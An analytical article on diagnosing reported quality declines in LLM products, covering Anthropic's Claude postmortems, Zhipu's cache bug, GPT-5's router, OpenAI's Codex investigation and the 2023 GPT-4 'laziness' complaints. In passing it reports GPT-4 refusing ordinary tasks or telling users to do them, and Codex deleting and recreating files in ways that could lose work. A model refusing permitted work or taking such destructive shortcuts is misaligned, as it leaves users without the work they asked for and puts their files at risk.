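No company runs 1.5 million benchmark tasks to check a routing change. Even at the peak, the fault would have been hard to see, because 16% was the share for a single hour and most test suites take longer than that to finish. But sending short requests straight to the long-context servers would have revealed the fault there in fewer than a hundred tasks. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. By this arithmetic, that will help most if it records which server handled each request and compares the servers, since pooling the results would again hide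 a rare fault in the average.

There was an easier test for the corrupted tokens, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether the answers are good. English answers almost never contain Thai, so a program that searches them for Thai characters produces almost no false positives. If a fault puts Thai characters into one answer in 10,000, a scan of 30,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one affected answer.

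Some outside engineers thought Anthropic should have tested the code more directly. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the developer Mike Hearn objected to an apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks that one piece of code gives the right result. The program Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug only printed its output for a person to inspect, and the company's remedy was mainly more evaluations. His criticism is fair for the top-k operation, because a test could compare its output with an exact sort for many batch sizes. But a test that runs the operation by itself might well miss a bug that disappears when neighbouring operations change, and no unit test of the sampling code would have found the misrouted requests.

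User complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. Anthropic knew about the increase but had no clear way to connect reports to particular deployments, and it did not suspect a change that looked routine. Comparing daily complaint counts with a list of recent changes would have pointed to the load balancer weeks before the postmortem, though the list would also have included other deployments from that week.

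### What outsiders could check

Most of this account relies on Anthropic's own statements. Only the company could see which servers handled which requests, so nobody else can confirm the figures of 0.8%, 16% and 30%, or that the weights stayed the same throughout.

In a status notice of 29 August, preserved in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.1 had suffered from "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling" between 25 and 28 August, and blamed an update to its inference stack, the software that runs the model. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours and found the admission notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. The dates match those of the corrupted tokens, which suggests that the notice and the postmortem describe the same fault.

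Anthropic's documents disagree on some dates. The postmortem gives 28 August as the end of Opus 4's problem, but Anthropic was still rolling back the update for that model on the afternoon of 29 August. *Model output quality* (2025), a log of Anthropic's status updates, dates the Haiku fault from 26 August to 5 September. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August for the start of that fault and 4 September for the rollback. Anyone matching complaints to deployments should allow for errors of a day or so.

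Users who kept transcripts could search them for stray foreign characters and check whether these fell within the stated dates. They could also check whether answers from Bedrock and Vertex AI were free of them, since Anthropic said that the token faults had not affected other companies' platforms. Specialists with access to TPUs could try to reproduce the compiler bug, because the approximate top-k operation and the precision setting are publicly documented.

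Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality on purpose is harder to check. Many users suspected that the company served a weaker Claude when demand was high. Anthropic replied in the postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Eight days earlier, on the status page, it had made the narrower claim that it never does so *intentionally*. The qualifier matters because all three faults involved software for handling traffic or saving computation: a load balancer, a runtime optimisation and a fast approximate search. Since the compiler bug depended on batch size, Haiku's quality may even have varied with the time of day without anyone intending it, so users who noticed that Claude was worse at busy times could have been right even if Anthropic never weakened it on purpose.

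An outsider can send the same tasks at busy and quiet hours and compare the scores. A difference would be evidence that load affects quality, but it would not show whether anyone intended it. Finding no difference for a month would not prove that the company never lowers quality when load is high.

### Garbled answers under heavy load

In a 2026 case, high load unintentionally lowered the quality of a model's output. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, handles hundreds of millions of calls a day from coding agents, and users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in complex tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's technical post, engineers ran the model on their own machines and saw nothing wrong, so they concluded that the model itself was probably not the cause. The anomalies appeared only when they imitated the live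 system and raised the load, and even then in only three to five of every 10,000 requests.

The cause was in the KV cache, where a serving system stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Zhipu uses one group of machines to read requests and fill the cache, and another to write the answers. When the second group stopped working on a request, it could reassign that request's memory while the first group was still writing to it. The late data then overwrote part of another request's cache. Under light load, the system would rarely reassign memory quickly enough for this to happen. Zhipu fixed the bug by making the second group wait for confirmation that all writing had finished. Another bug let the model read cached data before the data had finished loading.

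Zhipu looked for bad answers in live traffic by monitoring speculative decoding, in which the next few tokens are quickly drafted and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the model keeps rejecting the draft, its cache may no longer match the text, and if it accepts almost everything, it may be stuck in a loop. Once an answer has passed 128 tokens, Zhipu now stops it if the average accepted run falls below 1.4 tokens. It also stops any answer whose acceptance rate exceeds 96%. These thresholds will stop some good answers, since a model copying out a long table produces very predictable text. But the monitor works without anyone reading users' conversations, and the need to read them was one of Anthropic's difficulties in 2025.

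According to the summary, the main fix cut the rate of anomalies from over 0.001% to below 0.0003%. That starting rate is much lower than the 0.03% to 0.05% in the experiments under load, so the two figures probably measure different things.

### The broken router at GPT-5's launch

A faulty router can also send requests to the wrong model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it introduced a router that assigned each prompt to one of four variants of the model, with an optional thinking mode for harder tasks (VentureBeat, *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*). Many users found the new model disappointing. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

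The explanation is plausible, because a hard question that goes to a fast variant will get a worse answer even if every variant works as designed. But Altman didn't say how many requests the failure had affected or where they had gone. He also announced that OpenAI was changing the router's decision rule, so if GPT-5 did seem smarter on 8 August, users could not tell how much of the improvement came from the repair and how much from the new rule.

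Users also had other reasons to complain. They were comparing the new model with older ones, some of which had just disappeared from the menu, and OpenAI soon agreed to let paying users return to GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) pointed to years of extravagant promises, which made disappointment likely whatever the router did. Fixing the router would not have resolved complaints about GPT-5's style or broken promises, so complaints that continued the following week need another explanation.

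Users had no good way to test the router that day because ChatGPT did not show which variant had answered. They could turn on thinking manually and retry a failed question, but a better answer would be weak evidence of a router fault, since more thinking improves answers to hard questions anyway. Altman promised to make the choice of model more visible, which would let users check whether the bad answers all came from one variant.

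### The search for a decline in Codex

OpenAI found no single explanation for complaints in autumn 2025 about Codex, its coding agent. Public reports that Codex was performing worse increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user wrote that it had been really good in preview but was now "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks". OpenAI's usage and product metrics showed no obvious problem, but the company assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time.

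*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), by Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux, describes the investigation. The team first changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. All OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as customers. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on for some requests and not others) to narrow the possible causes. A squad then spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time, while the team sorted through more than a hundred reports a day.

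OpenAI found two faults in the serving system. First, evaluations on each type of hardware showed that the model performed slightly worse on some older machines. The team had also modelled how hourly user retention varied with the model, software version, time of day, hardware and other features of a request, and the results gave some support to this finding. OpenAI withdrew the machines. The second fault was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike any the model usually processed, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

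Other findings lay outside the serving system. More sessions were using compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to free up space, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. The model itself sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could lose work if something interrupted it halfway. It also retried slow commands with longer and longer time limits, so users thought the service had slowed down, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. People were also connecting more external tools to Codex, which made its job harder.

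Much of what the team checked was harmless. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model and compared the exact tokens that different versions had sent over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance. The team also evaluated web search, successive client versions and the system prompts from the previous two months, and found no regression.

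Tibo concluded that no large fault explained a consistent decline, and that a mixture of small faults and changes in use was more likely. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks its evaluations used, so readers can't work out how large a regression those evaluations would have missed.

OpenAI's investigation missed at least one problem. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces it to a release of 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. Before any logging started, a security routine in the client removed settings that tell other programs where to find their libraries. On some computers, numerical programs that Codex ran then used slow substitutes for those libraries. In one benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24, and work meant for a graphics card could slow down a hundredfold. Users would see only that Codex had become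 slow and that its commands timed out.

OpenAI had tested every client version from before that release to the latest, but presumably not on computers set up this way. The developer could find the cause because the client's code is public. He reported it on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault was in software on the user's own machine, so no test of OpenAI's servers would have found it.

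OpenAI has not always published this much. In May 2026, users reported that GPT-5.5 had got worse in Codex. Within a day, Sottiaux announced that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of degradation (aiscroll, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*). He did not say what the issues were, and OpenAI did not follow up with a postmortem. Users learned that they had probably been right, but not whether the cause was in the servers, a prompt or the client.

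### Signs of a serving fault

A behavior that comes from training should appear at about the same rate wherever and whenever the same weights run with the same inputs and settings. Serving faults usually vary, so the most useful details in a complaint are often the time, the platform and the exact request.

The first step is to compare platforms. Suppose a developer sends the same 100 saved requests to Sonnet through Anthropic's API and through Bedrock in the same hour, and the answers from Anthropic's API are clearly worse. The weights should be the same in both places, so the serving system is the most likely cause. If both sets of answers are equally bad, the serving system could still be at fault, because companies can share faulty software, as they did to a small extent with the routing error.

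Serving faults also tend to start and stop when engineers deploy or withdraw a change, and some vary with load. To detect these patterns, a tester has to send the same set of tasks around the clock. Users' own conversations are a poor guide because people may bring harder work on a Tuesday morning than on a Saturday night.

Many serving faults are intermittent, so the same request can fail and then succeed a minute later. Random sampling can cause this too, so the tester has to compare failure rates rather than single results. Comparing conversations also helps, because sticky routing can keep a conversation on one faulty server. If a session has gone badly, the user can copy its full history into several new sessions and ask for the next step again. An empty session would not be a fair comparison, because shorter sessions often go better. If the original session keeps failing and most of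 the copies succeed, the original session's server may be at fault.

Symptoms such as foreign characters or broken formatting are also evidence of a serving fault, but not proof. GPT-5-Codex's file deletions came from the model's behavior, while its lapses into Korean came from a sampling bug. A user could not have told from the transcript whether the model or the serving system caused each problem.

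The strongest evidence comes from a rollback, which only the provider can do. If engineers restore the old serving software without changing the weights and the fault disappears, then the weights alone did not cause it. The evidence is stronger still if they can reproduce the fault, as Zhipu did by raising the load. Anthropic was never able to do so for the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, so it remains uncertain whether that bug affected the model.

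Some serving faults show none of the earlier signs. If a provider moved every server to a less precise number format on the same day, answers would be slightly worse everywhere and at all hours, and the change would look like new weights. A fault in a prompt or harness can also look like a serving fault, because it too disappears when engineers undo the change. Sending the same requests directly to the API helps separate these cases because it bypasses the product's own prompt and harness.

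## Tracing changes in prompts, settings and surrounding software

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April 2026, attributed that spring's complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but the serving system and the API worked normally.

| Change | In effect, 2026 | Models | Symptom |
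|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

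Because the changes overlapped and affected different users, the complaints looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could neither reproduce the problems nor distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

The user's installed version of Claude Code matters as well as the date. Anthropic fixed the second problem in version 2.1.101, so anyone who had not updated still had the bug after 10 April. Claude Code's changelog gives the date of each release, and the command `claude --version` shows the installed version.

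### A default that Anthropic lowered on purpose

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code used high effort by default. The model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic made medium effort the default and explained why in a dialog in the product.

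The tests detected this loss of quality, and Anthropic considered it worth the time saved. The loss may have been larger on heavy users' long, difficult jobs, and an average over ordinary tasks would hide that difference.

The software worked as Anthropic had designed it, so this change was not a bug. Users could reverse it with one command, but most kept the new default, even after Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible selector. They did not necessarily prefer it. One developer wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off and reversed it.

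The reversal may not have reached everyone at once. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reported that the 7 April changelog entry listed a return to high effort for API-key users, Team and Enterprise customers, and users of cloud platforms such as Bedrock. That list omits individual subscribers, although the postmortem dates the whole reversal to 7 April.

### Reasoning deleted after an idle hour

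Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has access on later turns to its reasons for earlier edits. The harness resends the whole conversation every turn, and Anthropic caches the processed text to avoid reprocessing it each time. After a long enough pause, the text drops out of the cache and the server has to process everything again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme case given by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. If a user returns after an hour to a session of 900,000 tokens, the next message alone would use up a significant part of that user's allowance.

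To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But Claude Code kept removing it every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose Claude is rewriting a function and decides to leave a helper function alone because two other files depend on it. The user then leaves for two hours. When the user returns, Claude can still see which edits it made, but it can no longer see why it left the helper alone. Under the intended design, it could work out the reason again and keep it. With the bug, new reasons also disappeared after a turn or so, so Claude might edit the helper and break the other two files. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn.

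The bug also interfered with the cache, which works only while the beginning of the conversation stays the same. Claude Code kept deleting earlier text, so the server had to process the conversation again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trials by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only after an idle hour, so a benchmark that runs each task without a break would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One affected only Anthropic's internal systems, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If the change also suppressed the bug for customers, fewer of them encountered it than the postmortem suggests, but Anthropic published no count.

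Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. In his commentary on the postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) said he had eleven open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. A test suite for a coding tool should therefore include a task that stops for over an hour and then continues.

### A length limit that arrived with a new model

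Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. Before the model's release, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression. During the later investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. In one evaluation, the limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not say how many tasks the evaluation contained or whether 3% meant percentage points. If a company runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

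Anthropic shipped the limit on 16 April, the day it launched Opus 4.7. Anyone who switched to the new model that day got new weights and a new prompt together. Let $s(\theta, c)$ be the average quality with weights $\theta$ and prompt $c$, where 0 marks the old version and 1 the new. The change that the user experienced was

$$s(\theta_1,c_1) - s(\theta_0,c_0) = \underbrace{[\,s(\theta_1,c_0) - s(\theta_0,c_0)\,]}_{\text{new weights}} + \underbrace{[\,s(\theta_1,c_1) - s(\theta_1,c_0)\,]}_{\text{new prompt}}$$

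A user comparing 15 April with 17 April measured only the combined effect of the new weights and the prompt change. If the weights had improved quality by two points and the prompt had lowered it by three, Opus 4.7 would have seemed one point worse than its predecessor, although it was the better model. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 could make a clearer comparison because only the prompt changed for them. Anthropic's test on Opus 4.6 therefore matters most here, since it showed a loss in a model whose weights were already two months old.

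A system prompt can also change a model's behaviour far more visibly. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates modified the system prompt of xAI's chat model Grok on the social network X.

### What the Laurenzo analysis measured

The most detailed evidence from users appeared three weeks before the postmortem. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, reported on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying her team had noticed the decline since February.

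Her report covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file. The same figures appear in benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis that Claude wrote from one developer's logs. These are some of its measurements:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
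|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These differences are much too large to be chance. Claude's behaviour in these logs changed in a way that would produce the mistakes the developer described, such as edits that broke surrounding code. The cause is harder to tell from the logs, because other things changed at the same time.

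The developer's work also changed. In February the developer ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project. In early March this rose to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the analysis imply that the first period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each later period. The number of files read per edit also depends on the task, and it had already fallen from 21.8 in the first week of the data to 6.3 in the second, when the developer was still satisfied.

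The model also changed. The data begin on 30 January, and Anthropic did not release Opus 4.6 until February, so the earliest sessions must have used an older model. The analysis does not separate results by model, so part of the decline could come from new weights.

Some of the analysis's other figures are unreliable. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the developer wrote the script in response to the decline, so it may not have been running before then. The developer could check by running it on the saved transcripts from before 8 March. The total of 173 also doesn't match the script's category counts, which add up to 149, or its daily counts, which add up to 176. The analysis also reports that API requests rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341. The February figure can't be complete, because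 the developer sent 5,608 prompts that month and each prompt needs at least one request.

### Whether Claude was thinking less

Laurenzo inferred that Claude had become careless because it was thinking less. Claude Code began omitting the text of Claude's thinking from some local transcripts on 5 March, and from all of them by 12 March. The analysis therefore estimated the amount of thinking from a field called the signature. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that this field contains the full thinking in encrypted form, so a longer signature should mean more thinking. In 7,146 blocks with both a signature and visible thinking text, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971.

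The estimated median length of the model's thinking was about 2,200 characters until 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after the thinking text was hidden. By the analysis's own estimates, nearly all of the reduction came before the text was hidden, and the amount of thinking hardly changed afterwards. Yet according to the analysis, the disappearance of the text "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality.

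This supports Cherny's reply, which he posted on Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the text affected only the display, not how much Claude thought. It also saved time because summaries of the thinking no longer had to be written. Users could turn the summaries back on.

His reply does not settle what caused the earlier fall. He suggested two causes. The first, the change to medium effort, came too late to explain a fall in February, since he dated it to 3 March. The second was adaptive thinking, in which the model decides on each turn how long to think instead of using a fixed budget. It fits the dates better because it became the default on 9 February with Opus 4.6, but the new weights arrived at the same time and could also have caused the fall. Less thinking is also not necessarily a fault, since a model that thinks only briefly about simple steps will have a lower median.

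Another user provided further evidence about adaptive thinking by giving Anthropic the identifiers of five bad sessions. In a second post, bcherny confirmed that every request in them had used high effort, so the new default was not responsible. Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it made up facts, such as an API version number, while the turns with deep thinking were correct. He said that his team was investigating and suggested switching adaptive thinking off. The user tried this and soon reported more bad sessions. Anthropic cannot estimate how often the problem occurred from five sessions that a dissatisfied user picked out, but it can rerun specific turns from them with a fixed thinking budget.

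Laurenzo's team may not have been affected by the medium default either. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, reports that she told Cherny the team had already been using maximum effort for some time and that it had not helped.

The analysis also claimed that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load, but the data do not support this. Its evidence was that the median signature length in the best hour of the day was 8.8 times that in the worst, compared with 2.6 times before the text disappeared. But the best hour, 1 a.m., contained only 13 blocks of thinking. Without it and another hour with 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6.

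### Benchmarks that seemed to show a decline

The fall in accuracy that BridgeBench reported, and that Calcraft disputed, became the best-known measurement of the episode. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reported that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six shared tasks the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single made-up answer, and nobody had repeated the runs. If every task counts equally, the 24 new tasks must have averaged about 64% to bring the overall score down to 68.3%. They were probably just harder. (Calcraft's 87.6% does not match BridgeBench's own 83.3% for the first run, so the two figures may use different measures.)

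The postmortem does not explain the fall either. When BridgeBench published its second result on 12 April, Anthropic had already reversed the effort change and fixed the caching bug, and had not yet added the length limit. A test through the API would have avoided all three problems.

Nolan reported two other measurements. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had found a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His figure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the 3% drop in Anthropic's evaluation. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are almost the same, and they do not compare Claude Code before and after any of the three changes.

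### What the postmortem confirmed

| Users' claim | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March and April | Confirmed |
| Claude was thinking less by default | Confirmed, as a deliberate change |
| Claude forgot its reasons and repeated itself | Confirmed, as a bug |
| Usage limits ran out faster | Probably an effect of the same bug |
| The decline began in February | Not confirmed, since the first change was on 4 March |
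| Adaptive thinking left some turns without any thinking | Not in the postmortem, though Cherny had found examples |
| Hiding the thinking reduced it | Denied by Cherny |
| Anthropic weakened Claude to save computing power | Denied |

The last claim is hard to settle because two of the changes did save computing power. Medium effort uses fewer tokens, and deleting old reasoning was meant to reduce the computing power needed to resume idle sessions. Anthropic said that it wanted to shorten waiting times and help customers stay within their limits, but a company short of computing power could have made the same changes, and Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Anthropic also knew that medium effort would lower quality slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the postmortem's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, unless that statement refers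 only to the models themselves.

Anthropic's public explanations also lagged behind its fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (16 April 2026) reported that the company had answered questions about the complaints by pointing to Cherny's 6 March post about the effort setting. Anthropic had already fixed the caching bug when the article was published. Axios also mentioned the theory that users' standards had risen, which the postmortem doesn't rule out as a contributing cause.

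InfoQ reported two later complaints that the postmortem does not cover. One was that Claude Code handed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expected. In the other, a Reddit user said the length instructions were still in the system prompt after 20 April. This user's workaround improved the output, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the workaround also made Claude reread its sources, so the improvement does not show that the length limit caused the problem.

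### Changing one layer at a time

To find which layer is responsible, a tester has to keep the weights fixed and change one thing at a time. The first step is to request a snapshot by its full model ID and record the version of the harness, the effort level and, if possible, the system prompt. If a new model arrived on the same day as the complaint, the tester should also run the old model in the new harness.

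Next, the tester sends the same requests directly to the API. If the API's answers are as good as before and the product's are worse, the cause is in the prompt, the settings or the harness. If both have got worse, the cause is more likely to be in the serving system or the weights. For a coding agent, sending the user's message alone is not a fair test, because the harness also supplies files, tools and the earlier conversation.

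A better method is to record the complete request that the harness sends, then resend it with one part changed. A proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the API, can make the recording. The Laurenzo analysis used one to confirm that the text of Claude's thinking no longer arrived. Such a recording might also have exposed the caching bug without any benchmark, because on every turn Claude Code sent the API an instruction to discard all but the latest block of reasoning.

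The third step is to restore the old settings one by one. Suppose the user who asks for functions with tests gets both in 80 of 100 tasks at high effort and in 65 of the same 100 at medium. If the number returns to about 80 when the tester switches back to high, the setting is very likely responsible. *The Claude Code Nerf* advised readers to raise effort to the maximum and turn off adaptive thinking together. This may help someone who needs to get work done, but it doesn't show which setting made the difference. Testing all four combinations would show that, and also whether one setting matters only when the other is on.

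Problems that depend on a session's history need a separate test. For the caching bug, the tester would copy a session, continue one copy immediately and the other after more than an hour, and compare the next ten turns.

The last step is prompt ablation. If $c$ is the full prompt and $c_{-i}$ is the prompt without line $i$, then the effect of removing that line is

$$\Delta_i = s(\theta, c_{-i}) - s(\theta, c)$$

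A positive value means the model does better without the line. Measuring this for every line of a 40-line prompt takes about 35,000 runs if each line needs about 860 tasks, as the three-point fall in the tracker example did. At the 5% significance level, about two harmless lines will look harmful by chance.

Starting with the lines that changed takes fewer tests. If the new prompt differs from the old one by 16 lines and scores worse, the tester can remove half of the new lines, see whether the score recovers, and continue with the half that contains the cause. If a single line is responsible, four comparisons will find it.

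Prompt lines can also lower quality in combination, as Anthropic said the length limit did with other prompt changes. Suppose a prompt has two instructions to be brief and the model scores 57%. Removing either one leaves the score at 57%, because the other still keeps the answers short, but removing both raises it to 60%. A tester who only removed lines one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the score. The tester should therefore also add each new line to the old prompt by itself, which in this example would lower the score from 60% to 57% each time.

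Outsiders can do all this only if they can read and replace the system prompt. They usually can't in a chat app, but through the API they can write their own prompt and vary one detail. Developers did this with the date in December 2023, when they suspected that it was making GPT-4 "lazy".

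## The GPT-4 laziness complaints of late 2023

The developers who tested the date were trying to explain complaints that began in November 2023, soon after OpenAI released a new model called GPT-4 Turbo. Users said that GPT-4 left code unfinished, refused tasks, or told them to do the work themselves. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints within weeks and later announced versions that were supposed to be less lazy, but gave no cause in its announcements.

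### From the release to the claimed fix

OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo at its developer conference on 6 November and released a preview snapshot, `gpt-4-1106-preview`, through the API. Paul Gauthier, who develops an open-source tool called Aider for editing code with a language model, tests new models on 133 short Python exercises. Aider's *Code editing benchmarks for OpenAI’s “1106” models*, an early independent test, reports that the snapshot solved 53% of them at the first attempt, compared with 46–47% for earlier versions of GPT-4. It was also at least twice as fast as the June version.

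The complaints started in November 2023. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that month that his anecdotal testing suggested GPT-4 might have become lazy. He said it still knew how to do the tasks but told users to do them themselves, according to CIO Dive. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* mentions users who noticed refusals after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) describes the opposite complaint, from Reddit users who asked for a short summary and got an essay.

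On 8 December, the ChatGPT account on X replied, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). If the statement is accurate, ChatGPT had the same weights from 11 November until at least 8 December. The statement does not cover the system prompt, the output limits or the serving system, and it does not describe what the 11 November update changed. It is also consistent with the users' complaints, since that update could have introduced a fault.

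OpenAI released a new snapshot, `gpt-4-0125-preview`, on 25 January 2024. OpenAI said in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) that the snapshot completed tasks such as code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". On 4 February, Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", again without saying what had been wrong.

### Why a fault can go unnoticed for weeks

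In a second post on 8 December, OpenAI said that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", so customers and employees might take a long time to notice. It did not think the model had changed itself.

Aider's results make this plausible. Gauthier found that GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of his 133 short exercises, the ones with the most code. Suppose a user sends 20 requests a day, 2% of them are long coding jobs, and the new model leaves half of those unfinished. The user will see one unfinished answer every five days on average, and three in about two weeks. Someone who started on 11 November would see the third around 26 November.

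OpenAI's own tests could miss such a fault too. The company said it compares a new model with the old one on offline benchmarks and in A/B tests, which give the two versions to different groups of users. Suppose the new model does 20 points worse on long coding requests, which make up 2% of the total, and two points better on the rest. Its average rises by about 1.6 points, so it would win an A/B test, and adding more users would make that result more certain. To find the fault, someone would have to examine the results for long coding requests separately.

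But the same delay would appear if OpenAI had changed the system prompt in late November, or if people had read about lazy answers and started to look for them. Complaints would also have increased as more people used the model. By late January, GPT-4 Turbo received more than 70% of the requests from GPT-4's API customers.

### The winter-break test

By December, some users suspected that GPT-4 had learned from its training text that people do less work in that month. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested the idea through the API (quoted in Willison, 2023). He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task, to implement a machine-learning method without libraries, and changed only the month in the system prompt. He collected 477 completions each for May and December. The May completions averaged 4,298 characters and the December completions 4,086, a difference of about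 5%, and a t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

The p-value corresponds to a t-statistic of about 5.2, which gives the size of the effect in standard deviations:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx 5.2\sqrt{\frac{2}{477}} \approx 0.34$$

The standard deviation was therefore about 630 characters, three times the difference between the months. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen December answer would be longer than a May answer about 41% of the time, so no user would notice the effect by reading a few answers.

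Another user repeated the test with 80 completions for each month and got p ≈ 0.089, according to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, a second-hand summary. This counts as a failed replication at the usual 5% level, but a test with 80 completions per group has only about a 56% chance of detecting an effect of the size Lynch found. An 80% chance requires about 140 per group. The p-value implies a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. If December's answers were again shorter, the two results agree fairly well, but the summary does not give the direction of the difference. CIO Dive reported that other users also had trouble reproducing the effect, but gave no sample sizes.

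Matei Zaharia, who had helped compare GPT-4's March and June snapshots, told CIO Dive that the difference in length was small and "could well just be due to chance". Chance variation between answers is a poor explanation with 477 completions per month. A better objection is that any two dates might give different lengths, for reasons unrelated to winter.

Later research supports that objection. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the prompts of six open-weight models. Switching between two dates in 2024–2026 changed answer length by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. They compared single answers generated without random sampling, so their figures can't be compared directly with Lynch's averages. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models on dates throughout 2024 and found no season with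 consistently better scores. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

Neither study tested GPT-4 Turbo, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy, not length. An individual model's output could still vary with the season. Zahran and colleagues found that, for one small Llama model, January dates shifted the output five times as much as its median date did.

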